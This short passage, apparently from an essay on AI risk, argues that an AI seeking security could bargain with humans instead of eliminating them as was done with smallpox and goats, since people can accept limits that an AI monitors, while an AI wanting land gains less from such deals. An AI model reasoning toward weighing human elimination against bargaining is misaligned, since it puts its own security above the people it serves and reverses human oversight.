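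The ability to bargain may matter just as much. Eradication was the only way to permanently end the damage from smallpox and goats, because neither could agree to limits. People can agree to limits, let an AI check that they are keeping them, and offer to punish those who don't. An AI that wanted only security would therefore have an alternative to elimination that humans lacked in those cases, though an AI that wanted the land itself would gain much less from such an agreement.
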